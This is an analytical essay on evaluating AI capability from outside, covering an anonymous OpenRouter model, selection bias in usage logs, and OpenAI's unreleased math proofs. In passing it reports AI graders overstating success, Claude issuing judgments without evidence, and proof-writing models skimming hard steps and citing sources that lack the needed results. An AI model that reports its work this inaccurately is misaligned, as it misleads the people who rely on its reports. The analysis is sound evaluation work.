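Constantin describes a competing analysis of the token counts that pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, found one Reddit post arguing that the model couldn't be Chinese and another expressing high confidence that it was.

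Z.ai revealed Ox Alpha's identity a week after the release. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, the first model in the GLM-5 series designed from the start to handle images and video as well as text. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), the model's official listing, now also identifies it as GLM-5.3-Flash. The popular guess was right, including the detail about images.

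Identity was relatively easy to infer because there were few plausible makers and some clues were highly specific. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to have made a model, and a token match with one company is 50 times as likely if that company made the model as if another did. One match then raises that company's probability from 10% to 85%, and the investigator doesn't need to know how difficult the prompt was or whether the answer was correct. The match can still mislead, because one company can reuse another's method of dividing text into tokens, and the true maker may not be on the list.

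Wrong answers can also reveal a relationship between models. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both missed an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro matched 56% of the time, while the median for pairs from different companies was zero. But GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 matched only 1% of the time, so this test would not have shown that the same company made both. GPT-5 and Grok-4, from different companies, matched on 38% of the 21 questions that both missed. Since Li compared about 14,000 pairs from different companies, a few such matches could be due to chance.

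Other anonymous releases on OpenRouter in 2026 turned out to be early versions of Chinese models. Pony Alpha, from February, was Z.ai's GLM-5. Hunter Alpha, from March, was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Elephant Alpha, from April, was Ling-2.6-flash from Ant Group's Inclusion AI. OpenRouter identifies another, Space Bunny Alpha, as MiniMax M3.1 Flash. This pattern was some evidence that Ox Alpha was Chinese too, but American companies such as OpenAI and xAI had also tested models anonymously on the service.

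Nikolić's method gives a lower bound of 222 billion parameters for the released version of Pony Alpha, which has 744 billion, and 111 billion for the released version of Hunter Alpha, which has 1 trillion. If the anonymous versions behaved the same way, the test would have made Hunter Alpha look smaller than Pony Alpha, although it is larger.

### What early tests showed about Ox Alpha's ability

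In an early test that spread among developers, Ox Alpha solved about eight of ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and beat several well-known models. In a larger test by other users, it scored about 63%. Z.ai reports 63.4% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, a figure the hosting company Featherless reproduces. The last two scores may agree so closely partly by luck, since the users' harness and settings may have differed from Z.ai's.

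The early result was compatible with the later ones, because a model with a 63.4% chance of solving each task has a 23% chance of solving at least eight out of ten. The mistake was to treat the early result as a precise measurement. People are also more likely to share a surprisingly good result. If five people each ran an independent ten-task test on such a model, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them got eight or more.

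Z.ai puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 58.0% on the same benchmark, so by that measure Ox Alpha was ahead of a leading model, but only by about five points. Ten tasks are too few to detect a lead that small.

Another tester, Serafim Batzoglou, ran Ox Alpha on INDUCTION, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and only slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Batzoglou needed 551 calls to get 87 usable results, because many calls returned errors or empty answers. According to 极客公园, Batzoglou couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection to it was responsible. The usable results would be a fair sample if the connection failed at random, but they would overstate the model's reasoning ability if it tended to return nothing on the hardest questions. Even an outsider who records every attempt may therefore not know how to count the failures.

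Knowing the maker would have narrowed the range of plausible abilities, but not by much. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives DeepSWE scores of 66.9% for GLM-5.3 and 46.2% for GLM-5.2. Someone who correctly placed Ox Alpha in this family could still have expected a result anywhere between those two scores, or outside them. GLM-5.3's score happened to be within four points of Ox Alpha's official result, closer than the ten-task test, which was off by about 17.

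Size would have been a worse guide. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, yet it scored 17 points higher on DeepSWE. On Li's line, a model of this size would answer about 64% of the factual questions, and one the size of GLM-5.2 would answer about 70%. An evaluator who estimated size from factual knowledge, and capability from size, would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order for coding.

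A model's capability is sometimes easier to establish than its identity, if the test is designed to measure capability. In the spring of 2026, an anonymous video model called HappyHorse reached first place in the Video Arena run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. People in the arena compare videos without knowing which model made them. Alibaba didn't confirm until days later that one of its teams had built HappyHorse. The ranking didn't depend on knowing the maker, because the arena tested HappyHorse against known competitors under the same rules.

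## Records of everyday use

A company that runs a popular AI service has logs of millions of tasks, far more evidence than the ten tasks in the early test of Ox Alpha. But users decided what to ask and when to give up, so the logs are not a designed sample. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared records of this kind with a designed test of the same model.

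### Scoring two million records

The researchers randomly sampled one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million transcripts from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. A Claude.ai conversation can have many turns, but each API transcript was a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, because the data doesn't link one API request to the next.

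To protect users' privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than a person read the records and answered fixed questions about each one. Two of the questions were whether Claude had completed the task successfully and how long a competent professional would need to do it without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the report, most of the sampled use was also of Sonnet 4.5, so the model was mostly evaluating its own work.

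The researchers checked the Claude.ai answers against a human researcher's, using a small set of conversations on which users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic examples. They describe the measures as directionally accurate, meaning that a type of task with a higher score probably does go better, but the percentages aren't exact.

Claude judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API transcripts successful. It estimated that a person would have needed 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task and 1.7 hours for the average API task. The researchers then grouped the records by type of task, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and fitted a straight line relating each type's success rate to the estimated time a person would need.

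### Three time horizons for one model

The human time at which the line reaches 50% success is roughly comparable to METR's time horizon. The table gives the results for Sonnet 4.5 and METR's figure as Appel and colleagues cite it.

| Evidence | Who chose the tasks | Human help | Human time at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | METR | None | About 2 hours |
| API transcripts | Developers and businesses | One prompt | 3.5 hours |
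| Claude.ai conversations | Individual users | Often several turns | About 19 hours |

Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and later models have much longer horizons, so the gap between the three figures is the interesting result.

The 19-hour figure is the least secure of these figures because success on Claude.ai fell so slowly with task length that the researchers had to extrapolate to find where it would cross 50%. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours, so the line crosses 50% within the range of the data.

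Both lines also depend on averages for types of task, and a single type, such as debugging, can range from a small fix to rebuilding a program. If Claude succeeds mostly on the small fixes, the averages understate how quickly success falls with length. Averaging by type may also explain why the overall success rate in the API data was 49% on tasks averaging only 1.7 hours, although the line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours.

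### Tasks that users expect to work

METR gives every model the same tasks, while users choose which tasks to bring to Claude, a difference Appel and colleagues call fundamental. Someone who expects Claude to fail at a task, or thinks it would take too long to explain, will probably do it another way, so the records won't include any failure that would have occurred.

Suppose a model suits half of all 16-hour tasks, and it completes 50% of those and 10% of the rest. Its success rate on a designed test that samples all 16-hour tasks is 30%. If users can tell the two kinds of task apart and bring the model only the suitable ones, its success rate in everyday use is 50%.

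The effect on the time horizon is more dramatic. Suppose each halving of a task's length adds half a logit to the log-odds of success. At 3.5 hours, the model then completes 75% of the suitable tasks and 25% of the unsuitable ones, which is 50% overall. The designed test gives a horizon of 3.5 hours, and the usage records give 16 hours for the same model. (The match with the API figure is a coincidence.)

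Selection can also hide progress. If a new model completes half of the tasks of each kind, its result on the designed test rises from 30% to 50%. Users who notice the improvement start to bring both kinds, and their success rate stays at 50%. For this reason, Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not look better in their data.

The range of tasks changes too, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one example from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a staff member made eight code contributions, and work they wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time a human would need for all eight.

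### Help from the user

Appel and colleagues also point out that users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of eight two-hour steps, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one. If it works alone and never notices its mistakes, it completes all eight 0.4% of the time. If a user checks every step and allows up to four independent attempts, the chance of completing each step rises to 94%, and the chance of completing the whole task rises to 60%. The record would then contain a success on a 16-hour task by a model with a two-hour horizon.

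How much users intervene depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and office products. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session for the same kind of output had one human prompt.

In March, Anthropic (2026) published evidence on how much the user's experience matters. It compared February conversations by people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with those by everyone else. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

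If new users succeed 67% of the time, a gain of 4 points equals only 0.19 logits. But the Claude.ai line falls by about one point for each extra hour of human time, so the same gain would move the time horizon by nearly four hours.

Practice may not explain the gap. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people for whom Claude worked badly may have stopped using it, so their failures wouldn't count in the experienced group. The comparison also doesn't show how much either group added to what Claude would have done alone.

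Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured users differently, by how well they understood the task at hand, and found a larger gap. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's understanding. A success counted as verified only if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad user occupation group. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise, a difference of 0.8 to 1.0 logits.

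This difference may be partly circular, because the model inferred expertise from the same transcript. One clue was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

### Errors in the model's scoring

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. The novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and at least partial success in 77%.

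When success falls slowly with task length, small marking errors can greatly change the length at which it reaches 50%. The API success rate drops by roughly 3 points for each extra hour. If the model's marking overstated success by 4.5 points at every length, the corrected rate would reach 50% at about 2 hours instead of 3.5. That would match METR's figure even if users had not selected their tasks. The same error on Claude.ai would reduce the 19 hours to about 15.

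METR's study shows how such errors arise. METR used GPT-5 to judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. GPT-5 tended to count a session as a success when the user quit without complaining. It also judged each transcript separately, so it could miss that a session was a second attempt at a task that had already failed.

Errors in the estimated human times also affect the horizons. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with human estimates for 34 transcripts. They typically differed by a factor of two to three, and most of GPT-5's were too long. If Sonnet 4.5's estimates were all double the true human times, the true horizons would be half as long, at 1.75 hours for the API and 9.5 hours for Claude.ai.

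Random errors in the times mix long tasks in with short ones. This flattens the line, so if it starts above 50%, it reaches 50% later. METR cites an earlier test by Anthropic in which Sonnet 4.5's time estimates for software tasks correlated at only 0.46 to 0.48 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. Averaging over many tasks of one type removes much of this noise, but not the errors that those tasks share.

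### Weighting by the chance of being observed

Statisticians have two main ways to correct for selection. The simpler one weights each observed task by 1 divided by its chance of entering the records, so tasks that users rarely bring count for more.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks of 16 hours each, half suitable and half not, with the same success rates as before. Users judge suitability imperfectly and bring 80% of the suitable tasks and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

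| | Tasks brought | Successes | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 500 | 250 |
| Unsuitable | 100 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | | 1,000 | 300 |

The raw success rate is 42%, and the weighted rate is the correct 30%.

To calculate these weights, the evaluator has to know at least how many tasks of each kind users did not bring to the system. The evaluator also has to see what led users to bring some tasks and not others. If suitable and unsuitable tasks look the same in the data, every task gets a weight of 2, and the estimate stays at 42%. Every kind of task also needs some chance of appearing in the data. If users bring no unsuitable tasks, there are no results for those tasks to weight.

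### Modelling selection and outcome together

The second method allows for users choosing tasks for reasons the evaluator can't see. It gives each task two scores. Users bring the task if its selection score is above zero, and the system succeeds if its outcome score is above zero. Each score depends partly on known features, such as the task's length, and partly on hidden factors that follow a normal distribution. The hidden parts of the two scores have a correlation ρ, which is positive if users can spot promising tasks from details missing from the data. James Heckman developed the best-known models of this type in the 1970s to study wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs.

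Suppose a system would succeed on half of a set of similar tasks, and users bring half of them. The success rate among the tasks they bring is then

0.5 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% if ρ is 0, 67% if ρ is 0.5 and 100% if ρ is 1. An observed rate of 67% could therefore come from a system that succeeds on half of all such tasks, or from one that succeeds on two-thirds of them if its users choose tasks without regard to suitability.

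To estimate ρ reliably, the evaluator needs a variable that affects whether users bring a task but not whether the system succeeds at it. Offering free access to randomly chosen users might work. If these users bring more tasks and the system succeeds at a smaller share of them, the extra tasks were less promising on average, and the size of the drop indicates ρ. Without such a variable, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden factors follow a normal distribution.

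### What outsiders can obtain

A company's logs don't include tasks that users never brought to its AI, so even Anthropic would need other data to make either correction. Outsiders usually can't see the logs. Public collections of conversations exist, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that they overrepresent casual use.

That article describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and counts. Since nobody could read the conversations, scoring errors were hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a question demands a judgment, Claude gives one even if the conversation contains little evidence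 for it. Category totals also allow only coarse weighting, because two tasks in the same category may have had very different chances of reaching Claude.

An evaluator with ten published outputs usually has no list of the tasks the developer left out, and can't randomly change what the developer publishes. Even correct weights would be of limited help with so few outputs. Suppose eight of the ten have a weight of 1.25 and two have a weight of 5, the same proportions as in the example above. The usual measure of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only 6.4. Each of the two heavily weighted outputs carries a quarter of the total weight, so a marking error on either one would change the estimated success rate by 25 percentage points.

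## Published results from unreleased models

During 2026, OpenAI published mathematical proofs by AI models that only the company could use, which put outsiders in the position of the evaluator with ten outputs. Proofs are among the easier outputs to judge, because experts or a computer can check them. But OpenAI disclosed much more about its failures in some releases than in others.

### First Proof in February

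First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own work. In February, the organizers published ten problems they had already solved. Each had a proof of at most five pages, which they kept private for a week while anyone could try the problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this round as an informal experiment, with no rules for participants and no official grading.

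OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published an attempt at each. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), expert feedback suggested that at least five of the proofs were very likely correct, and several others were still under review. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but withdrew that judgment after the organizers and other mathematicians commented.

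Because outsiders had chosen the problems and OpenAI published an attempt at every one, an evaluator could see failures as well as successes. But if the five proofs were correct, the attempt at problem 2 was wrong and the other four were undecided, the model solved between five and nine of the ten problems. That puts its ability between 0 and 2.2 logits above the problems' difficulty, assuming they were all equally hard. This range is nearly as wide as the 95% confidence interval that comes from having only ten tasks.

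OpenAI describes its supervision of the model as limited, but people helped in several ways:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

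Adjusting for the choice among attempts could by itself lower the ability estimate a lot. If the model made three independent attempts at every problem and people always recognized a correct proof, solving five of the ten would imply a success rate of 21% per attempt and an ability estimate of −1.35 logits instead of 0. The other kinds of help are harder to adjust for. OpenAI says it asked for clarifications to make the reasoning easier to verify, but an expert who asks for more detail on one step may also be showing the model where the proof is weak.

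The proofs also came from several versions of the model, which was still in training. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalls that the model could already solve problems 9 and 10 when Lee first tried it, that it solved at least three more as training continued, and that it got "tangibly smarter day by day". Extra attempts alone could have produced similar results. On ten equally hard problems, a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would on average solve two at the first attempt and about five within three attempts, without improving. Training probably helped, but an outsider can't tell how much.

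OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calling it a "chaotic sprint" with a methodology that "leaves a lot to be desired". The safest conclusion was that, in about a week, the model and its helpers together could prove at least several research results that had no published proof.

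### First Proof in June

For the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves. They accepted only public models and harnesses that used them, so this round did not test a hidden model. The round still supplied most of the information missing in February.

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone | Public models, or open-source harnesses that call them |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof |
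| Freedom from human help | Not verified | Nearly guaranteed |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Models that tried the problems beforehand | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think | GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |

Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further human input. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one harness had a technical fault on problem 6.

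Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on problem 4 no system made substantial progress.

Even under identical conditions, seven problems solved in June against OpenAI's five in February would be weak evidence of progress, because the difference is 0.85 logits and its standard error is about 0.93. The seven passes also belong to four systems combined. If the systems were equally good and succeeded independently, each would need only a 26% chance per problem for the group to solve 70% of them. The combined total is consistent with the best system having passed anywhere from two to seven problems, so an evaluator interested in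 one system needs its separate results.

How the organizers selected the problems further complicates the comparison. They wanted problems that a standard approach wouldn't solve, so they let the authors try each candidate on several public models with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the ten problems used in the test. This selection can make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of half the candidates and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, for an average of 35%. On the problems it fails the first time, its average chance on a second try is only about 25%, because it fails the harder ones more often.

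The effect in June was probably smaller than in this example, since the organizers discarded only two candidates after these trials. It may still have favoured ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because the organizers did not try the problems on that model beforehand. It was not available under the privacy terms they required.

The grading standards also differed. In February, readers were trying to decide whether the proofs were correct as written. In June, referees could pass a proof containing an error if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

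The June problems also show that human effort can be a poor predictor of how hard a problem is for AI. Before the test, the authors recorded how long their own proofs had taken. Larry Guth spent a third of his working time on problem 4 for about two weeks, and no system solved it. Problem 5 took three mathematicians four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

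Problem 2 is an even clearer case. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had spent about four years, off and on, solving a closely related problem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. If "fairly quickly" means a week, and each doubling of human time adds half a logit of difficulty, as in the earlier example, an evaluator who used four years instead would overestimate the difficulty by nearly 4 logits.

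Judging the proofs took expertise. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the systems tended to write out routine steps carefully and skim over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the results they needed. A reader who checks only the parts that are easy to check would therefore overrate these proofs. Outsiders could make the same mistake with proofs from an unreleased model, unless a computer has checked them.

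### Ten open problems in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. They included a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them. OpenAI says nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade.

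This was much stronger evidence of what the system could do at its best than the February release. The problems had no known solutions to copy. The model wrote each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the logic, so outsiders didn't need to rely on a panel of experts to decide whether the proofs were correct.

People worked with the model on the manuscripts and the Lean versions, but OpenAI states that its system generated the mathematical arguments. The model's original drafts would show how much the people added, but OpenAI instead released the model's accounts of how it found each proof. These accounts are closer to recollections than records, because the model reconstructed them from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish (Willison, 2026).

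In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of the ten results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes him calling the narration for that result "interesting but opaque". Yuen said it makes an intuitive leap from the problem statement to the key idea, then gives calculations showing that the idea works. He did not yet understand the proof, and expected that checking the calculations would not explain why anyone would have thought of the approach.

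OpenAI did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, and said it hadn't spent much on each. Marcus calls the ten results "a numerator without a denominator" in *Two critical updates re*, a sceptical commentary on the release.

The cost figure has the same gap. OpenAI reports that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 per solution. (Willison read the $2,000 as the cost of each result, which would make the total ten times as high.) OpenAI's figure leaves out the problems Astra failed to solve, and it may leave out failed attempts at the ten it solved. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, counting only the successful attempts would have lowered the cost per solution from roughly $10,000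 to $300.

The difficulty of the ten problems is also uncertain, since some may have stayed open mainly because few people worked on them. One commenter quoted by thezvi joked that an AI result in someone else's field looks like the end of mathematics, while one in your own field means an AI has beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the past ten years.

Part of a model's result can also come from earlier published work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by a researcher named Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. The result is still new, but less remained to be proved after 2016 than the problem's age suggests.

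Even so, the ten results establish an impressive lower bound on capability. Epoch AI used the term "existence proof" for earlier AI results of this kind, such as the one on the unit distance problem. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), these earlier results show that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics but leave several questions open, including how significant such results usually are.

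### Repeating the August results with Claude Fable

OpenAI did not report results from an existing model on the same ten problems, so readers couldn't tell how many of them required Astra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, supplied part of this comparison by giving the problems to Claude Fable, which was already public. Fable solved five within 24 hours. Alpöge described the runs as fully autonomous, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's volume conjecture, so Fable was probably not copying Astra's proofs.

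One interpretation is that Astra was only a modest advance. The mathematician Elliot Glazer attributed the August release to a "concerted elicitation effort" and thought Sol could have achieved part of it. Marcus suggested that OpenAI's main achievement may have been identifying which open problems suit current AI, and that many systems may be able to solve those problems once someone has found them.

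thezvi draws a different conclusion. Fable's five solutions show that Fable was better at mathematics than people had realized, and they take nothing away from what Astra did. Astra also had to succeed without anyone knowing in advance which problems were within reach. People who gave Fable and Sol other unsolved problems did sometimes get good results, but less often. In thezvi's view, outsiders did not have enough information to say whether Astra was a step change.

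The ten problems are a biased sample for comparing the two models, because OpenAI included only those that Astra had solved. Suppose OpenAI tried 100 problems, of which 80 were impossible for both models, and each model had a 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. Astra would solve about ten, OpenAI would publish those, and Fable would then solve about five of them, even though the two models were equally able.

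In this example, Fable would also have solved about five of the problems that Astra missed. An outsider could use such problems to compare the models without knowing how difficult any of them were. Let P(A) and P(F) be the chances that Astra and Fable solve a given problem, and let θ(A) and θ(F) be their abilities. In the Rasch model, the chance that only Astra solves the problem, divided by the chance that only Fable does, is

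P(A)(1 − P(F)) / [P(F)(1 − P(A))] = exp(θ(A) − θ(F))

The left side is Astra's odds of success divided by Fable's, so the difficulty cancels. Astra alone solved five of the problems. If Fable alone had solved five others, the estimated difference in ability would be 0. If Fable alone had solved only one other, the difference would be the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.6 logits in Astra's favour. If it had solved none, the data would set no upper limit on the difference. Counts this small leave a wide margin of error, and the comparison is fair only if both models get similar numbers of attempts. Outsiders would need the list of problems that Astra failed to solve to run this test, but OpenAI did not publish that list.

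There is some evidence that the problems were beyond slightly older models. About a month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the problem Yuen knew best, about quantum games, and it made little progress. If Alpöge numbered the problems in OpenAI's order, Fable's five solutions included one to this problem. But Yuen's trial was a single effort with a different model, so the difference could be due to the model, the prompt or luck.

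Alpöge works for an OpenAI competitor and so had an interest in the outcome. This matters less than it would for a reported score because other mathematicians can check the proofs. The number of attempts Fable made is a more important uncertainty, because a day of computing could cover one attempt at each problem or a hundred.

### October's 372 results

On October 6, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from another internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the online repository contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. This time, outsiders could compare the number of results with the number of problems the model was given.

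OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the repository, states that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about disclosure, and it published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

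If each group of papers corresponds to one problem, the model had some success on 372 of 4,000 problems (9.3%) and failed on the rest, which a list of its successes alone would not show. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. If the model used as much computing on each problem it failed to solve, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

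A success rate of 9.3% still isn't an estimate of ability, partly because the rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of 4,000 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | −2.3 |
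| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | −2.8 |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% | −3.2 |

The last row is a minimum, because some correct proofs may not have been translated into Lean yet, and OpenAI planned to add more translations. By October 10, authors had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which hardly changes the rate. With 4,000 problems, the sampling error is only about 0.05 logits, while the choice of definition moves the estimate by up to 0.9 logits.

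The difficulty of the problems matters even more. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, a gap of 2.1 logits. If the test conditions were the same, the October problems could have been about 2.1 logits harder for an equally able model, or the October model could have been that much weaker on equally hard problems.

A problem's importance is a poor guide to its difficulty. The October results covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI's model therefore had some success on at least 18% of those it tried, compared with at most 8% of the other problems. If the ranking didn't take the new results into account, the most important problems were easier for the model than the rest, perhaps because mathematicians had already built more theory around them. OpenAI may also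 have used more computing power on them.

The 9.3% rate applies only to the conditions under which OpenAI ran the model, which were cheap by its standards. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to the *Scientific American* report quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI attributes both that solution and the October results to its internal frontier model, so an evaluator who treated 9.3% as the limit of the model's capability would underestimate it.

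The October release helps answer a question Marcus raised in August about whether AI could solve only problems that suit a certain kind of search. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases and checking each one. The other 294 (79%) were proofs of general statements. The 372 problems may still have had something else in common, and a list of the roughly 3,600 failures would be the best way to find out.

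### August and October compared

Even if outsiders know how many problems a model was given, they also need to know how many times it tried each one. OpenAI's statement that most October results came from a single prompt describes only the successful proofs. It would still be true if OpenAI had given the same model the same prompt ten times and published the proof that worked. The average of three hours per result doesn't show how many attempts there were either, unless it includes the failed ones.

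The table shows how much it helps to know the number of problems tried. It applies the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to both releases and gives the implied ability minus difficulty, in logits, if all the problems in a release were equally hard. OpenAI didn't say how many problems it tried in August, so the first three columns use hypothetical totals.

| Attempts per problem (N) | August, 20 problems tried | August, 100 tried | August, 1,000 tried | October, 4,000 tried |
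|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.2 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 10 | −2.6 | −4.5 | −6.9 | −4.6 |
| 100 | −5.0 | −6.9 | −9.2 | −6.9 |

For August, the estimates span more than 9 logits, because neither the number of problems nor the number of attempts is known. For October, only the number of attempts is unknown, and the estimates span 4.6 logits. If OpenAI guaranteed that it had made at most ten attempts at each October problem, the average success rate per attempt would be between about 1% and 9.3%, a range of 2.3 logits.

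None of these numbers shows whether the October model was better than Astra, because each one measures ability relative to the difficulty of that month's problems. OpenAI could connect the two scales by running both models on some of the same problems.

The October rate also doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI tried the same problems again. Suppose the model had a 9.3% chance of solving each of the 4,000 problems in one attempt. After ten attempts at each, it would have solved about 2,500. Now suppose instead that it was certain to solve the 372 problems it solved and had no chance on the others. Ten attempts would then produce the same 372. A single total can't distinguish these two models, although the first would be far more useful to someone with a large computing budget.

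Running a model a fixed number of times on each problem can show whether it has the same small chance on every problem or reliably solves a few. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem in its own set of open problems, with a limit of one million output tokens per run. If a model solves 10% of these problems at least once and they are all equally hard for it, its success rate per run is 2.6%, and about 96% of the problems it solves will have only one success in four runs. If it reliably solves a small group of problems and has no chance on the rest, each solved problem will have four successes.

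## What this means for evaluating AI systems from outside

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model the company began training on August 28, 2026, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics by September 21. Nobody outside the company could test it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely.

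Some of the people involved want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then have only published results to judge the models by, while the companies' staff used them every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of both companies agreed in September that AI development needs to slow down. An agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce if outsiders couldn't tell roughly how capable each company's best model was.

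### What each disclosure would settle

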